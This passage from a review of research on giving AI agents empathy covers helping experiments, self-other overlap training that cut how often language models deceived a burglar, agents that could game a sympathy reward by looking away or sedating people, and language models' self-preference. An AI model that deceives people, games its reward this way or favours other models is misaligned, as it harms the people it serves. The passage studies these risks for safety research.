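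When the occupied vat stood on the shortest route to the goal, an agent with neither addition freed the person in 98.7 per cent of episodes, because smashing the vat shortened its route. When the vat stood to one side, that agent never freed anyone, while the agent with both additions freed the person 99.8 per cent of the time. An observer who had seen only the first layout would have thought both agents wanted to help. Tong and colleagues, like Batson, could distinguish them only by removing the selfish reason for helping.

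### Training language models to represent self and other alike

Today's leading AI systems are large language models, which learn first by predicting text and then through further training. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues tried to give such models something like the self-other overlap that researchers had found in kidney donors' responses to pain.

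Carauleanu and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one prompt, the model wanted to steal an object and had to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a man called Bob wanted to steal the object, and the model had to suggest a room to him. They compared the model's internal activity at one layer for the two prompts and trained the model to reduce the average squared difference between them.

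In the main test, the model and Bob, a burglar, wanted the same valuable object, and Bob asked which room it was in. Recommending the room with a cheap object counted as deception. Two further tests used different stories, a treasure hunt and an escape room. The table shows how often each model deceived Bob.

| | Mistral (7 billion parameters) | Gemma (27 billion) | CalmeRys (78 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
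| Burglar, before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Burglar, asked to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Burglar, after training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Treasure hunt, after training | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Escape room, after training | 59.2% | 6.6% | 0.5% |

The training greatly reduced deception in the main test, and the models could still tell themselves from Bob. When asked where Bob thought an object was, two models were still always right, and the third was right 95 per cent of the time.

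But the training prompts nearly give the model the answer. A thief who suggests a room to himself will choose the one with the object he wants, so a model that treats Bob's question in the same way will tell Bob the truth. In the two larger models, the effect extends to other stories, though in each story a competitor still asks where something is. Mistral failed in the treasure hunt, so the effect doesn't always extend even to stories this similar.

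It is also less certain that overlap caused the change in Gemma. Carauleanu and colleagues first measured one type of layer and found no change in overlap, then measured another type and found an increase. Even a well-established effect on honesty would not show that a model valued anyone, since a model that cared about the owner of the valuable object would have good reason to mislead a burglar.

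In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) call the overlap method "primarily intuition-driven" and object that it requires researchers to identify correctly where a model represents itself and others. They propose that a system could recognise other agents by checking whether a modified version of itself would predict their movements. In a small grid world, a system that started from an agent trained to collect food learned to imitate another agent heading for a corner, despite a decoy that moved at random. This method can help a system work out what another agent is trying to do, but it provides no motive to help.

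### Looking away from distress

A person can improve their sympathy reward by ending a friend's suffering or by no longer noticing it. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes points out that people also protect themselves by deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, is unimportant, or is doing fine. An artificial agent could face the same choice between helping and looking away that separates empathic concern from personal distress. Suppose it loses 8 points if it watches someone in distress without helping, 5 if it helps, and 1 if it turns its camera away. If it only maximizes points, it will turn the camera away.

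Neither Yoshida and Man's agent nor Zhao's had this option. If Zhao's agent could have painted its companion green, its reward would have given it no reason to prefer a rescue. A more capable machine might sedate people or train them to smile. Byrnes notes that sympathy gives even humans some motive to slip antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks, though he thinks the desire for approval usually stops them.

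Builders could make escape harder. In Byrnes's theory, merely thinking about a friend's suffering is unpleasant, so closing one's eyes is not enough. But an agent might also learn to avoid the thought. An agent that wanted its companion to be out of danger would be safer, because it would see that paint doesn't achieve this. It could have acquired this desire through reward, as a praised child may, and still be a psychological altruist. However, until paint is available, it would behave just like an agent that wants its companion green. Experimenters could adapt Batson's method by giving Yoshida and Man's agent a button that blocked its partner's signal with less effort than fetching food.

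### Favouritism and an agent's own kind

An engineer copying Byrnes's circuit could prevent sympathy from turning into spite by keeping f positive for everyone, but would still have to protect the agent from people who exploited its concern. Zhao and colleagues tested their agent with a companion that often faked distress. Over ten trials, the agent carried out 124 useful rescues and 63 useless ones, and completed its own task only four times. When it also checked whether its companion's surroundings were dangerous, the useless rescues stopped. Zhao and colleagues accept that a more skilful deception would be harder to detect.

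A more basic problem is whom the agent would count as its own kind. The flag in Byrnes's theory depends on signs of being human. A builder could program an agent to detect faces and voices, but the agent might then care about a doll and ignore a person who communicates only by text. Yoshida and Man's agent could read its partner's energy level only because both expressed it in the same way, and a computer has no body like ours.

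Resemblance could also lead a machine to favour other machines. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that language models associated more positive things with themselves than with rival models. Telling a model that it was one of its rivals changed this preference. These associations do not show that the models would sacrifice a person's interests for their own. But the change suggests that what a model treats as itself can depend on a single sentence in its instructions, which would make it a fragile basis for concern about humans.

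### Hinton's maternal instinct

In August 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should try to give AI systems something like maternal instincts. The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He admitted that he did not know how to build such instincts.

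Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, disagreed with this framing and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. He proposed building in objectives and guardrails that could not be overridden, including empathy and submission to humans.

Hinton's suggestion is close to Churchland's and Preston's view that concern for others began with care for offspring. But maternal care in animals is often selective, and in rats it depends on hormones and on signs that a pup is present. An engineer would need substitutes for both the hormones and the signs. Byrnes's circuit does not supply them, and he thinks love depends on other circuits that his theory does not cover. Even if the engineering succeeds, Li's worry remains, because a good mother often overrules her child.

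### Railton's alternative

The philosopher Peter Railton suggests relying more on learning than on copied instincts. In a 2020 chapter, *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, he argued that children acquire much of their moral competence through general learning abilities, as they do with language. They learn what other people want and intend, what will hurt them, and which ways of acting let people live together. Artificial systems might likewise learn to respond to the morally relevant features of a situation, even if they had no feelings and were not full moral agents.

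This approach avoids some of the problems with copying an instinct. A system that had learned why suffering matters to people would not need them to look like itself to value them, and it could learn that a smile is sometimes false. It could also use experience to correct its mistakes in cases no programmer had foreseen.

The main difficulty is motivation. Yoshida and Man's agent had information about its partner's need and still let the partner starve, and research on psychopathy also suggests that moral understanding does not guarantee concern. Railton could answer that a system learning among people would find that it does better by cooperating. But if that were its only reason to cooperate, Byrnes's argument about childhood habits would apply, and the system's concern might fade once it no longer needed anyone's help. Researchers could test this on a small scale by training agents to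 cooperate with partners they depend on, then removing the dependence and continuing the training to see how long the agents keep helping.
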